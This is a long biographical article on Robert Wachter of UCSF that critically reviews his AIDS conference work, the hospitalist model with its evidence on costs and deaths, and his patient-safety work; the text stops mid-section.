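# Robert Wachter: a career in hospital medicine, patient safety and medical AI

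## How did Robert Wachter come to lead medicine at UCSF?

Robert M. Wachter (born in New York in 1957) is an American physician and author who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a public university that teaches only the health sciences. He is best known for coining the word "hospitalist" in 1996 with Lee Goldman, his chairman at the time, to describe doctors whose main work is the general care of patients in hospital. He has since written books on medical error, the computerisation of medicine and, in 2026, artificial intelligence in health care. He is a general internist, a doctor trained in the internal medicine of adults who does not specialise in one organ or disease.

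Wachter rose through jobs in which he organised other people's work, starting with an AIDS conference that he agreed to run at 31. His department is the largest of the 28 in UCSF's medical school, according to the UCSF Department of Medicine's *Department Leadership*, and much of its reputation rests on research. Such departments tend to pick established researchers to run them, but Wachter had given up on a research career by his mid-thirties.

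### Political science, then medicine

Wachter earned a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1979 and a medical degree there in 1983. In a 2015 profile in the alumni magazine Penn Medicine, he attributed his unusual major to an interest in politics and in how organisations behave. He also told SF Senior Beat that he had read an article giving political science majors a good chance of getting into medical school (*Robert Wachter, the doctor who is pioneering the use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

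John Eisenberg showed Wachter how to combine the two subjects. Eisenberg founded Penn's division of general internal medicine and later headed the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. He studied why doctors practise as they do and whether their care works. Wachter told Penn Medicine that he saw this as a way to be a good doctor while also thinking about how the system runs.

Wachter came to San Francisco by chance. In *Message from the Chair*, he recalls that Eastern Airlines was selling a month of unlimited domestic flights for $600 the year he graduated, so he went to look at UCSF's residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school. One day there convinced him. He planned to go home after three years, he later wrote in the department's *Chair's Corner*, but he stayed on as chief resident. He then left for a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation fellowship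 at Stanford that trained young doctors in research and health policy, and joined the UCSF faculty in 1990.

### The 1990 AIDS conference

By then he had published on the treatment of AIDS patients, and UCSF had made him programme director of the Sixth International Conference on AIDS, of which it was the main sponsor. Senior colleagues promised that he would learn how policy and politics work. The conference met in San Francisco from 20 to 24 June 1990 under the theme "From Science to Policy", according to UCSF Library's *Sixth International Conference on AIDS Records, 1988-1990*. In *A Community of Patients*, a book chapter on O'Reilly's site, Wachter listed 4,000 scientific papers to judge, 12,000 participants and 1,500 journalists, and admitted that he had understood almost nothing about activism when he took the job.

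The worst of his problems was an immigration rule. In 1987 Congress had passed an amendment by Senator Jesse Helms that required the government to bar foreigners with HIV, both visitors and immigrants. Kathleen McGowan described what followed in a law journal review of Wachter's book (McGowan (1993), *The Fragile Coalition*). In April 1989 officials in Minneapolis detained a Dutch AIDS educator on his way to a health conference, and the San Francisco organisers realised that the same could happen to their own delegates. They lobbied, and in May the Justice Department offered a waiver. It lasted 30 days, excluded ordinary tourists and left a mark in the traveller's passport, from which every later border guard could tell that the holder had HIV. Europeans refused it. Under threat of a wider boycott, the department announced a second waiver in April 1990, which let people coming for ten days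 or less to an approved conference skip the visa form's question about HIV. Wachter pointed out that this was a pretence, since anyone who asked for the ten-day waiver was probably infected. Nearly a hundred groups and governments boycotted the conference anyway.

The activists who came had a longer list of grievances. Most belonged to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, and they gave each day of the week its own theme, according to Melloy's *Activists Recall 1990 AIDS Confab*. On Tuesday they protested against the entry ban at the immigration office. On Wednesday people with AIDS climbed the barricades around the convention centre to demand a say in what researchers studied and which treatments they pursued. Thursday's protest was about San Francisco's overstretched system of volunteer care. Friday's was about research and services for women, and the police arrested 140 people that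 day. *The week ACT UP shut SF down* (Marke B., 2015) also lists the neglect of drug users and people of colour, and the laws against needle exchange, among the activists' grievances.

On the last day the protesters drowned out Louis Sullivan, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, with whistles and air horns. The Los Angeles Times ran an article titled *Did AIDS Protest Go Too Far?* (1990), and accounts from people who were in the hall differ. In a report written that day and printed in the Roanoke Times (1990) the next morning, the Associated Press found many doctors and scientists upset by the disruption. Speaking 25 years later, Tim Kingston, a journalist who also took part in the protests, remembered a huge number of delegates turning their backs on Sullivan and walking out to join the Pride parade. Both may well have happened. In an interview carried by the Roanoke Times (1990)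 on 26 June, Sullivan called the protesters "not worthy of trying to form a coalition."

Wachter had kept notes, and in 1991 he published them as *The Fragile Coalition: Scientists, Activists, and AIDS*. Its main conclusion was that patients and research subjects, not only those with AIDS, would demand an active voice in medicine through the 1990s. Doctors might find this slow and unpleasant, but he called it "undeniably right." The organisers had tried to act on the idea by involving activists in all parts of the planning, and McGowan credits that decision for an opening day without the disruption everyone expected. Publishers Weekly's review of the book partly credited Wachter's work behind the scenes for the collaboration.

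Wachter was too hopeful about what the coalition could win. As the book went to press, Congress had voted to let the health secretary revise the list of excluded diseases on medical grounds, and Wachter ended it by predicting that HIV would be removed from the list. Sullivan, whom the activists had shouted down, proposed removing it. His department then received 39,203 letters, 86% of which opposed the change. On 31 May 1991, just as the book was reaching the shops, the department kept the ban. It then received another 119,034 letters, 88% of them against keeping the ban, but the ban stayed. The 1992 conference moved from Boston to Amsterdam, and the conference did not return to the United States until 2012, after President Obama had lifted the restriction.

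McGowan thought the organisers had been short-sighted. A World Health Organization official had advised them to speak of "travel" rather than "immigration", which was more contentious, so they won a concession for conference visitors that left the rule itself in place. She also reminds readers that Wachter was not a neutral witness, since his job was to protect the conference. That seems fair, but his point about patients' voices does not depend on his forecast about visas and has held up better than the forecast.

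### Off the research track

A young academic doctor in 1990 was supposed to win grants, publish the results and win more grants. Wachter told Penn Medicine that this was "the job you're supposed to want", and gave several reasons for leaving it. A funding body had turned down a major proposal of his. He felt too sociable to work alone thinking up projects that someone might fund. The conference had also shown him that he was good at organising. In 1992 he became director of UCSF's residency programme, based at San Francisco General, the city's public hospital, but he said he still felt "a little bit adrift."

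Lee Goldman changed the course of Wachter's career when he arrived as chairman of medicine in 1995. Goldman found that the inpatient service at UCSF's main hospital still ran much as it had when he was a resident there 20 years earlier, so he put Wachter in charge of it and told him to work out a better model. The 1996 article on hospitalists came out of that assignment. Wachter became the founding chief of UCSF's division of hospital medicine, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *UCSF School of Medicine appoints Dr. Robert Wachter department of medicine chair*. By 2015 the division had more than 60 members, and he was also the department's associate chair.

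He also chaired the American Board of Internal Medicine, the private body that certifies American internists, from July 2012 to June 2013, according to The Org's *Robert Wachter*. Soon afterwards, doctors revolted against its recertification rules. The board had let them meet its requirements on a ten-year cycle, but from January 2014 it expected them to complete some approved activity every two years and told the public which doctors were meeting the requirements. Critics objected that the exercises took time, carried fees and had not been shown to improve care. In February 2015 the board's president, Richard Baron, apologised and suspended the most disliked parts, including the exercises in which doctors audited their own practice. The board still maintained that patients need some regular check that doctors' knowledge is current.

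Wachter has also advised technology companies, which matters more now that he writes about their industry. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Robert M. Wachter* (2016), reported that he had served on Google's healthcare advisory board. The Org's *Robert M. Wachter* lists him on the medical advisory board of Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. Both claims come from third parties, not from disclosures by Wachter. The Org also dates his UCSF chairmanship from 1995, about twenty years too early, so its Curai entry is worth confirming.

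In 2004 Wachter received the John M. Eisenberg Award, named after his old teacher at Penn, for work on patient safety, the field that studies and prevents harm caused by medical care. The trade magazine Modern Healthcare ranked him first on its 2015 list of the most influential physician-executives in the country, according to UCSF Health's *Robert M. Wachter, MD*. That ranking reflects his standing but is little evidence of results. UCSF's *Robert Wachter, MD* also lists him as an elected member of the National Academy of Medicine. His election, in 2020, recognised professional achievement and is the only one of the three honours decided by a vote of other leading figures in medicine.

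### The chairmanship

Wachter became interim chair of the Department of Medicine in July 2015 and accepted the permanent post a year later, as the department's ninth chair. In his acceptance letter to colleagues (*Robert Wachter Named Chair of the Department of Medicine*), he described the job as setting a direction and creating a place where good people want to work.

UCSF's Department of Medicine had about 3,000 faculty, trainees and staff, according to its *2019 biennial report*. SF Senior Beat gives higher figures of 1,000 doctors and 3,000 staff. It also wrongly describes Wachter as the doctor over all the other doctors at UCSF; surgeons, among others, belong to other departments. The Department of Medicine's doctors and staff work at UCSF's own hospitals, San Francisco General and the veterans' hospital, and the chair has to find the money for most of what they do.

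In a March 2016 address, *The State of the UCSF Department of Medicine*, Wachter said that only treating patients and asking donors for money produce a surplus at an academic medical centre. Research loses money even when the researchers are well funded, as do teaching, community work and some kinds of clinical care, including his own field, hospital medicine. A chair therefore spends much of the time moving money from the activities that earn it to the ones that don't. In his first months, Wachter put more than a million dollars into equal pay for women on the faculty, and the department was setting up a scheme to pay newly promoted researchers $50,000 a year towards their salaries.

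In the same address, Wachter published a poor result from a survey that asked doctors at UCSF's medical centre to rate it as a place to work on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, and well-regarded businesses usually get between +30 and +50. UCSF's score had been -11 the year before, and it fell to -22 after major spending on the problem. Wachter blamed lost autonomy and scattered campuses more than pay, and he named the electronic medical record as one of the causes.

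The department Wachter took over already received more research funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, than any other department of medicine. Its NIH funding was $182 million in 2015 and $234 million in the 2023 fiscal year, the latter according to the UCSF Department of Medicine. Consumer prices rose by about as much as this 29% increase, so he seems to have maintained the department's funding in real terms but not increased it.

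The pandemic made Wachter known outside medicine. He posted constantly on Twitter about Covid-19 and hosted online sessions with invited experts that drew millions of viewers on YouTube, according to SF Senior Beat. He has written that San Francisco's death rate from the disease was about a third of the national average, and he gives much of the credit to his department's work with the local community and the public health department. That work may deserve some credit, but comparing one wealthy city with a whole country can't show how much, because San Francisco differs from the rest of the country in many other ways.

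In 2025 Wachter took academic leave to finish his book on AI. UCSF School of Medicine's *Announcing Michelle Mourad, MD as Acting Chair of the UCSF Department* (2025) names Mourad, the department's vice chair for clinical affairs, as acting chair from 9 June and gives 30 September as the planned end of his leave. He returned as chair, and the department's website still listed him in that post in November 2026.

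His message to the department that January, *The Year Ahead* (2026), was about hiring. UCSF wants to treat many more patients outside the hospital, across the whole Bay Area, and Wachter estimated that his department might need the equivalent of 150 more full-time doctors. It could hire 750 academics who each see outpatients one day a week, which is roughly how the faculty has always worked, or 150 people who do almost nothing but see patients. He thought the second option was far more likely to succeed. But those doctors would expect market salaries, well above what UCSF pays its academics, and he asked whether the department could keep doctors working side by side on such different pay. He promised at least one open meeting before any major decision.

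## What did the 1996 hospitalist article propose, and was it right?

Wachter and Goldman proposed that doctors who work mainly in hospital should take over the general care of patients there. Until then, when an American adult was admitted with pneumonia, the doctor in a community hospital was usually the patient's own primary care physician, who visited before or after a day at the office. In a teaching hospital, residents usually did most of the work under a professor who supervised the ward for one month a year. In UCSF's *The Hospitalist Turns 20* (2016), Wachter recalled that these professors took on this role "somewhat reluctantly" and that very few saw it as their job to make hospital care safer or better value.

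Managed care, health insurance that controls costs by limiting which services and hospital days it pays for, made both arrangements harder to keep up. By 1994 over 50 million Americans belonged to such plans, according to *The hospitalism* (Michota, Lewis and Cash, 1998). Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, had added to the pressure since the 1980s by paying hospitals a set sum per admission, so a longer stay usually cost the hospital money. In Managed Care's *Use of Hospitalists* (2001), Wachter said that a primary care physician in the 1960s might have had 10 or 15 patients in hospital at once and spent nearly half the day there. By 2001, he said, such a doctor had one, and a hundred things happened to that patient while the doctor was at the office. Teaching hospitals were under financial pressure too, but a professor who spent one month a year on the ward had little reason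 to reorganise it.

### A name for an existing trend

Several medical groups had already split the work. In 1994 Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, decided to reorganise its hospital care around "hospital-based specialists". Wachter later wrote that Kaiser did this mainly to keep its other doctors available in their offices and to improve hospital care, and less to save money. According to Relias Media's *Hospital Medicine*, the Park Nicollet Clinic in Minnesota started its scheme the same year because its doctors disliked being on call at night and working the next day. At the Scripps Clinic in La Jolla, primary care physicians took turns admitting everyone's patients for a week at a time. Li (2008) pointed out in *Evolution of Hospital Medicine as a Site-of-Care Specialty* that Britain and Canada had used hospital-based doctors for decades.

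Wachter read about Park Nicollet and Scripps in trade magazines. Then he heard that a young UCSF colleague was leaving to become the "inpatient manager" of a community hospital, and he took the colleague to lunch. The job made sense to him, he recalled in *Reflections* (2006), and in 1995 he wrote about it for the UCSF residents' newsletter, which had a circulation of about 180, using the word "hospitalist". Readers told him to send the piece to a real journal, Goldman helped him polish it, and the New England Journal of Medicine published it on 15 August 1996 as "The Emerging Role of 'Hospitalists' in the American Health Care System".

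Wachter and Goldman don't quite agree on who coined "hospitalist". Goldman said in Columbia University Medical Center's *From Zero to 50,000* (2016) that they sometimes argue about it and have settled on "mutual discovery". In *The state of hospital medicine in 2008*, Wachter (2008) described the new doctor as someone "who I dubbed a 'hospitalist'". The newsletter supports Wachter's claim, although the account of it comes from him. He has never claimed the idea itself. When people introduce him as the inventor of hospitalists, he objects that he only spotted a trend early and "gave it a name that stuck".

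Goldman contributed more to the hospitalist model than to the term "hospitalist". He asked Wachter for a service in which a few selected professors would each spend several months a year on the wards, according to The Hospitalist's *HM Turns 20* (2016). Nearly all the earlier programs were in community hospitals. UCSF's was the first at a teaching hospital, where hospitalists would also train residents.

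### The argument and the objections

California Healthline's *Inpatient Care* summarised the article on the day it appeared. Wachter and Goldman defined a hospitalist as a specialist in inpatient medicine who manages patients in hospital as a primary care physician manages them outside it. They reasoned that managed care was shortening stays, which packed more treatment into each day, and that doctors needed special training to provide such intensive treatment. Their evidence was anecdotal reports from existing schemes of large falls in length of stay, costs and the use of specialists. They predicted that hospitals would keep adopting the model even though it challenged the assumptions of nearly everyone involved.

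"Hospitalist" was at first loosely defined as anyone who spent more than 25% of their time on inpatients, or whose main focus was general inpatient care, according to White (2008) in *The Hospital Medicine Movement*. This matters when interpreting the evidence, because some early "hospitalists" spent most of the year doing other work.

Many doctors hated the proposal. One wrote to the journal that people sick enough to be in hospital are the ones who most need their regular doctor, and that it was sad to see physicians "think like MBAs". Wachter and Goldman replied that outcomes, costs and satisfaction should settle the matter, not "passion or tradition". They also cited "irrefutable evidence" that hospitals were adopting the model, which was true but didn't show whether patients did better.

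The worry about handovers had more substance. A hospitalist first meets the patient at admission, knows little of the history, and sends the patient home a few days later to a doctor who wasn't there. Michota and his co-authors cited Germany as a warning. Hospital and office doctors there barely communicated and often repeated each other's tests, and hospital stays were among the longest in Europe. In *The Rising Tide of Hospitalism* (1998), the family physicians Saver and Doescher added that a stranger may be less sensitive to a patient's wishes about the end of life. But they admitted that family doctors already often broke continuity by sharing on-call duty.

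Wachter acknowledged that hospitalists disrupt continuity, but he argued in Managed Care that the old system offered little of it inside the hospital. A patient's doctor visited at seven in the morning, and then 40 other people saw the patient with nobody to coordinate them. UCSF's hospitalists faxed daily notes to the primary care physician, who was supposed to tell them about the patient's values and life story in return. Wachter's defence is stronger on whether a doctor is available during the day than on how well that doctor knows the patient. In a survey of Californian primary care physicians who had worked with hospitalists, 85% thought the quality of care had stayed the same or improved, but about a third thought the relationship between doctor and patient had suffered.

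Residents worried about losing their autonomy. When Wachter spoke at another university in 1997, a famous professor demanded to know how residents would learn if no one let them learn from their mistakes. Wachter answered that he was flying home the next day and would be annoyed if his pilot was there to learn from his mistakes. Other objections came from doctors who stood to lose work. Some primary care physicians relied on the income from hospital visits, as Wachter acknowledged in a later talk reported by The Hospitalist, and specialists expected to be consulted less often. Wachter's father, who lived in Florida, told him that a doctor he had met at tennis knew Wachter's name and hated him.

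### A society that opposed compulsion

John Nelson, an internist in Florida, had worked as a hospitalist since the late 1980s without having a name for it. After reading the article, he and Win Whitcomb, who did the same work in Massachusetts, contacted Wachter, and the three divided the work of building a specialty. Nelson and Whitcomb took on the professional society, while Wachter handled the academic work of conferences, training, a textbook and research.

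In the spring of 1997 Wachter held a conference at a Holiday Inn in San Francisco. He expected about 50 people, and about 150 came. At the end of the first day the three founders asked whether anyone would stay to discuss forming a society, and more than 100 did. When Nelson asked for contributions, people started passing $20 bills to the front. The founders called it the National Association of Inpatient Physicians because "hospitalist" was still a contentious word. They then negotiated an affiliation with the American College of Physicians, the internists' main professional body. They turned down an offer to become a section of the college and insisted on being equal partners, although it had 120,000 members and they had 87. Wachter became the society's first elected president in 1999, and in 2003 it changed its name to the Society of Hospital Medicine.

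Its first policy statement opposed compulsory hospitalist schemes. Some managed care companies had begun ordering primary care physicians to hand over their hospital patients. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) complained that these companies were now designing their own schemes, mainly to control costs. A Florida insurer dismissed a group of doctors, who suspected it was because they had refused to use hospitalists. The insurer denied this and quickly took them back. Florida outlawed such compulsion around the same time.

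Wachter called the compulsory schemes "egregious", but he also opposed laws against hospitalists, which he thought no more logical than laws against heart specialists. He has acknowledged that the society's position was also good tactics, writing in *Reflections* that it made the field much less vulnerable to being seen as a cost-cutting tool of managed care. That view was natural, since UCSF had named its own experimental team the "managed care service".

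### The savings in hospital

That experiment began on 1 July 1995, more than a year before the article, and is still among the best-designed tests of the idea. UCSF split its general medicine service in two and assigned patients by the day they arrived, so neither doctors nor patients could choose. The new service admitted 806 patients over the year and the traditional one 817, with the same residents, nurses and wards. Patients on the new service averaged 4.3 days in hospital and cost $7,007 each, compared with 4.9 days and $7,777 on the traditional service. That is a saving of 10%, although UCSF later put it at about 15%. Wachter and colleagues published the results in JAMA in 1998 and reported no difference in deaths, readmissions or satisfaction.

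The cause of the saving is less clear. Reviewing the trial in The Hospitalist's *Fiscal Benefits of Hospitalists*, University of Chicago researcher David Meltzer noted that only 57% of the supervising doctors on the new service did more than one month that year, so few of them were hospitalists in today's sense. They had also volunteered, and UCSF had told them to cut costs. Wachter's team thought the most likely cause was that the new service's doctors saw or discussed patients on the day of admission. In the second year the traditional service's doctors began seeing patients on the first day too, and the gap narrowed, according to Saver and Doescher. If Wachter's team was right, much of the benefit came from involving a senior doctor promptly, which doesn't require a new specialty. The trial was too small to rule out a real difference in deaths.

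Kaiser's experience raises the same doubt. Its hospitals with hospitalists cut the average stay by about half a day, but its hospitals without hospitalists later matched them. The hospitalist sites also had higher costs per stay and more readmissions within a week. At Park Nicollet, Michota and colleagues credited hospitalists with a 20% fall in the cost of a stay. Saver and Doescher looked at figures from the same clinic and found that the overall fall was not statistically significant.

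Still, researchers kept finding shorter stays. Wachter and Goldman reviewed the early research in JAMA in 2002 and reported that hospital costs fell by an average of about 13% and length of stay by 17%, with no general sign of harm. They were not neutral reviewers, and later estimates were smaller. In 2007 Peter Lindenauer and colleagues compared hospitalists with general internists and family physicians across 76,926 patients at 45 American hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, hospitalists' patients left 0.4 days sooner than general internists' patients, but cost only $268 less. Average costs were $5,129 for hospitalists, $5,397 for internists and $5,254 for family physicians, according to *Hospitalists shorten stays but don't save much money or more lives*, a summary of the study. The savings may have been small because hospitalists fit more tests and treatment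 into fewer days. Death rates and readmissions within 14 days were similar for all three groups.

### After discharge

A hospital can shorten a stay by treating the patient faster or by sending the patient elsewhere to recover. Lindenauer's team didn't count costs after discharge, so they couldn't tell how much of the saving came from shifting costs to later care. Kuo and Goodwin addressed this in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2011. They took a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 2001 to 2006, all of whom had a primary care physician, and compared those treated in hospital by that doctor with those treated by a hospitalist.

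Hospitalists' patients spent 0.64 fewer days in hospital and cost $282 less there, but cost Medicare $332 more in the following 30 days, according to MDedge's *Hospitalist Care Study Looks Back, Not Ahead*. They had 18% lower odds of going straight home, 18% higher odds of an emergency visit after discharge and 8% higher odds of readmission. Taken at face value, the figures mean hospitalist care cost about $50 more per patient. They also help explain why hospitals kept hiring hospitalists. Under Medicare's fixed payment, the hospital keeps what it saves on a short stay, while Medicare pays for much of the later care.

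Leading hospitalists dismissed the findings as outdated. The data were at least five years old, and hospitals had since put more work into discharge. But another hospitalist, writing in The Hospitalist, took the result more seriously. He wanted anyone who argued that better care was worth another $50 to show evidence that the care was better.

*Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?* (2011), a systematic review, found good evidence that hospitalists made care more efficient but little evidence that they improved patients' outcomes. Of the 35 comparisons of deaths in hospital, seven found significantly fewer under hospitalists. Deaths in hospital are also a poor measure here, because a doctor who discharges patients sooner will have fewer deaths in hospital even if just as many patients die overall.

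Stevens, Nyweide and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Hospital Resource Use and Outcomes Among Hospitalists, Primary Care Physicians*, avoided that problem by counting all deaths within 30 days of admission. They studied 560,651 Medicare admissions in 2013 for the 20 most common medical conditions. They also separated primary care physicians treating their own patients from other generalists covering for someone else, two groups that most earlier researchers had combined. They counted a doctor as a hospitalist only if at least 90% of the relevant bills were for inpatient care.

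| | Hospitalist | Own primary care physician | Other generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of admissions | 59.7% | 14.2% | 26.1% |
| Length of stay, adjusted | baseline | 12% longer | 6% longer |
| Discharged home | 64.0% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| Readmitted within 30 days | 23.0% | 23.0% | 24.3% |
| Died within 30 days | 10.8% | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| Odds of death, adjusted | baseline | 6% lower | 9% higher |

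The covering generalists had the worst results on nearly every measure, which makes sense, since they knew neither the patient nor the hospital well. This supports Wachter's case, because a covering doctor is often the realistic alternative to a hospitalist. But patients whose own doctor came to the hospital were the least likely to die, so the doctor who wrote to the journal in 1996 may have been partly right.

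### How far to trust the comparison

Adjusting for differences between the patients and hospitals removed most of the gap in deaths. Harvard Medical School, where some of the researchers worked, described 9% against 11% as the result "after adjustment", but those are the unadjusted figures. After adjustment, the odds of death were 6% lower than for hospitalists' patients, which would mean a death rate of about 10.2% instead of 10.8%, or roughly six fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions.

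It is hard to know whether better adjustment would remove the rest. Hospitalists have always taken patients who arrive with no doctor of their own, and such patients may be poorer, sicker or less likely to have help at home. Stevens and colleagues limited this problem by requiring at least one outpatient visit in the previous year. Even so, 29.2% of the hospitalists' admissions involved intensive care, compared with 25.6% for primary care physicians, and more of their patients came from nursing homes. The researchers reasonably did not adjust for anything that happened during the stay, because it may depend on the doctor. But intensive care also reflects how ill someone was on arrival, which billing records capture badly. However, patients treated by their own doctors had slightly more recorded chronic illness, and their advantage held at every level of recorded illness.

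Seth Landefeld, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, told reporters that it "does not show that the hospitalist model does not work", according to The Rheumatologist. He was right, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a large health system in British Columbia, across 248,412 hospital stays between 2012 and 2018, the odds of death were 29% higher under family physicians than under hospitalists and 24% higher under internal medicine doctors. However, those figures count deaths in hospital, a measure with the weakness already described. More recent writing hasn't settled the question, and a 2026 overview in The Hospitalist, the society's magazine, still cites early studies that found shorter stays with similar death rates.

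The evidence supports a modest version of the 1996 claim. Hospitalists shorten stays by roughly half a day and probably save hospitals some money. There is no good evidence that they reduce the total cost of an illness, and their effect on survival seems to depend on which doctor would otherwise have treated the patient.

### From 500 to 50,000

Wachter and Goldman's prediction about adoption came true faster than they expected. There were an estimated 500 hospitalists when Wachter was working on the idea, according to Penn Medicine, and more than 4,000 by 2001. He put the number at 15,000 in 2006, but an American Hospital Association survey that year found more than 20,000. Estimates for 2016 ranged from 44,000 to over 50,000. These counts depend on how much hospital work a doctor must do to be considered a hospitalist, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. Hospitalists'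 share of general medical care in hospitals also rose, from 9% in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2013, according to the Associated Press's *Is your own MD best in the hospital?* (2017).

Much of this growth had causes that Wachter and Goldman didn't foresee. In 2006 Wachter listed what he had missed. He had not expected regulators to limit residents' working hours, which left teaching hospitals short of doctors and led them to hire hospitalists, and he had overlooked children's medicine. He also wrote that he and Goldman had expected many hospitalists to be heart, lung or other specialists who did hospital work part of the time, but most turned out to be generalists. Goldman says that he made that mistake himself and that Wachter expected generalists. In their 2016 anniversary article, the two admitted that they "couldn't have predicted the growth and influence" of the field, as quoted in The Hospital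 Leader's *Hospitalists Get the Spotlight in NEJM* (2016).

Goldman was also worried by then about shift work. He and Wachter had wanted hospitalists to spend part of the year off the wards, teaching, doing research or improving how the hospital ran, and UCSF limited their clinical work to four to six months a year. Goldman told Columbia University Medical Center that this aim fits badly with shift work, in which doctors can do a good job while they are there and then go home with no stake in the system.

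In a 2006 article, Wachter wrote that his one "mild disappointment" was that he had expected stronger evidence by then that hospitalists made care safer and better. He also had "no doubt" that they had saved tens of thousands of lives and billions of dollars, but gave no source for either number. He was more careful in 2015, when he told Penn Medicine that he was "relatively agnostic" about hospitalists and that whichever system gave the best care at the lowest cost should win, though he added that hospitalists were doing that better than the old system. He was probably right about the cost of the hospital stay, but Kuo and Goodwin had already given him reason to doubt that hospitalists lowered costs in the month after discharge.

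## What did Wachter contribute to patient safety?

Wachter's main contribution was to collect what researchers knew about medical error, explain it to doctors and the public, and argue about what hospitals should do. He did little of the original research. Most of this work followed *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report that the Institute of Medicine, a private adviser to the American government, first released in November 1999. The institute's committee estimated that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. Even the lower figure was slightly more than the number of people killed on the roads.

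### The 98,000 deaths

The estimate came from two studies in which doctors reviewed old hospital records. In New York in 1984, 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event, an injury caused by medical care rather than by the illness. Of these events, 13.6% ended in death, and the doctors attributed 58% of all the events to error. Multiplying these percentages by the 33.6 million admissions in 1997 gives about 98,000 deaths. The lower figure, 44,000, came from a 1992 study of Colorado and Utah, but the same calculation with that study's percentages gives about 34,000. *How many deaths are due to medical error* (2000), a review of the committee's sources, couldn't establish how the committee had reached 44,000. It found good support for the rate of injuries but much less for the number of preventable deaths.

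Clement McDonald and two colleagues called the report "hot and shrill" in JAMA, as *Journal Reviews* (2015) recounts. They objected that the research had no control group, which it needed because many hospital patients are so ill they would have died anyway. In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this objection by having doctors review 111 deaths in veterans' hospitals. The doctors thought that 6% of the patients would have survived with the best care, but only 0.5% would have lived three months with their faculties intact.

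Lucian Leape had worked on the New York study and served on the committee that produced the 1999 report. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really* (2001), he replied that the 6% amounted to seven patients and was close to the 8% in his own study. He also thought it indefensible to discount an error because the patient was dying. That is a fair ethical point, but people also used the 98,000 figure to count the lives that safer care would save, and for that purpose it matters how long the patients would have lived.

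Kaveh Shojania, who worked with Wachter at UCSF on much of the work described below, gave a lower estimate. He told Healthy Debate (2019) that error probably accounts for about 2% of deaths, or 15,000 to 35,000 a year. Other researchers had by then claimed 250,000 deaths a year, which would make error the third leading cause of death in the country. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, criticised them for simply combining rates from earlier studies.

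### Why hospitalists took it up

Wachter was leading the new hospitalists' society when the report came out, and he worried that saving money was too dull a purpose for a specialty. "We need to own this," he recalled thinking in his interview with Penn Medicine. The danger was greatest in hospitals, and hospitalists were there all day. They adopted the slogan that they had two sick patients, the person in the bed and the hospital itself.

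He was open about the self-interest in this. In *Reflections* he wrote that the reports on error were a chance to "brand" hospitalists as indispensable, which gave hospitals and policymakers another reason to support them. The idea still made sense, because a doctor who works on the same wards for months can notice a faulty routine and has some reason to fix it.

### One patient and 17 errors

Leape complained that the death toll had distracted people from the report's main message, that competent people working in badly designed systems make most errors, so the systems should be fixed. This systems approach owed much to the British psychologist James Reason, who studied industrial accidents. It was hard to teach to doctors, who had learned to think of errors as carelessness.

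Wachter used stories to teach patient safety. He was executive editor of "Quality Grand Rounds", a series in the Annals of Internal Medicine in which outside experts analysed real errors from unnamed hospitals. UCSF's *New journal series will educate physicians about medical errors* (2002) announced eight articles. The first was Chassin and Becher's *The Wrong Patient* (2002).

"Joan Morris", aged 67, came to a teaching hospital for treatment of a bulging artery in her brain. Afterwards she went to the cancer floor instead of back to the heart-monitoring ward where she had started, and expected to go home the next day. "Jane Morrison", aged 77, was on the heart-monitoring ward, waiting for an invasive test of her heart's electrical system.

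At 6.15 the next morning a nurse in the heart laboratory phoned that ward and asked for "patient Morrison", giving no other details. Someone wrongly told the nurse that the patient had moved to the cancer floor, and staff there agreed to send the patient down. Morris's nurse, near the end of a shift, found no written order for the test but assumed that someone had arranged it. Morris said she knew nothing about the test and didn't want it. Her nurse told her she could refuse when she got to the laboratory.

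She objected again in the laboratory, so a nurse put her on the phone to the senior heart specialist. He had met Morrison briefly the night before and didn't realise he was talking to someone else. He told the nurse the patient had agreed to go ahead. A junior specialist was surprised at how little relevant information her notes contained, but had her sign a consent form anyway. At 7.30 a neurosurgery resident came down to ask why "my patient" was there. He left assuming his boss had ordered the test without telling him.

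The test began at about 8.00, with the senior specialist at a console from which he couldn't see the patient's face. Some time after 8.30, someone from the heart-monitoring ward phoned to ask why nobody had sent for Morrison, and a nurse told them to send her at 10.00. Another nurse noticed that Morris's name wasn't on the morning's list. "This is our patient," the junior specialist told her, and she didn't pursue it. The senior specialist didn't check Morris's notes until after 9.00, when a radiologist phoned to ask why she was having the test. He then stopped the test. He told Morris and her family what had happened, and she went home the next day.

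Chassin and Becher counted 17 errors, none of which could have caused the mix-up alone. The hospital had no standard routine for checking who a patient was, and the laboratory's computer couldn't exchange data with the hospital's main system. Chassin and Becher also suspected a "culture of low expectations", in which staff were so used to missing paperwork and uninformed patients that none of the warnings seemed unusual. They advised against punishing anyone, since there was no reason to think it would prevent a repeat.

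They listed the effort to shorten hospital stays among the pressures that make such errors more likely, because staff have less time to get to know each patient. Shorter stays are also the best-documented effect of hospitalists, so the specialty Wachter wanted to put in charge of safety was adding to this risk.

### Evidence, websites and books

In 2001 Wachter, Shojania and two colleagues edited *Making Health Care Safer* for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which Wachter's old teacher John Eisenberg then ran. They reviewed 79 safety practices and ranked them by the strength of the evidence and the likely benefit. The eleven highest-ranked practices included drugs to prevent blood clots in patients at risk, full sterile covering when a doctor inserts a catheter into a large vein, and beta-blockers for some patients having surgery.

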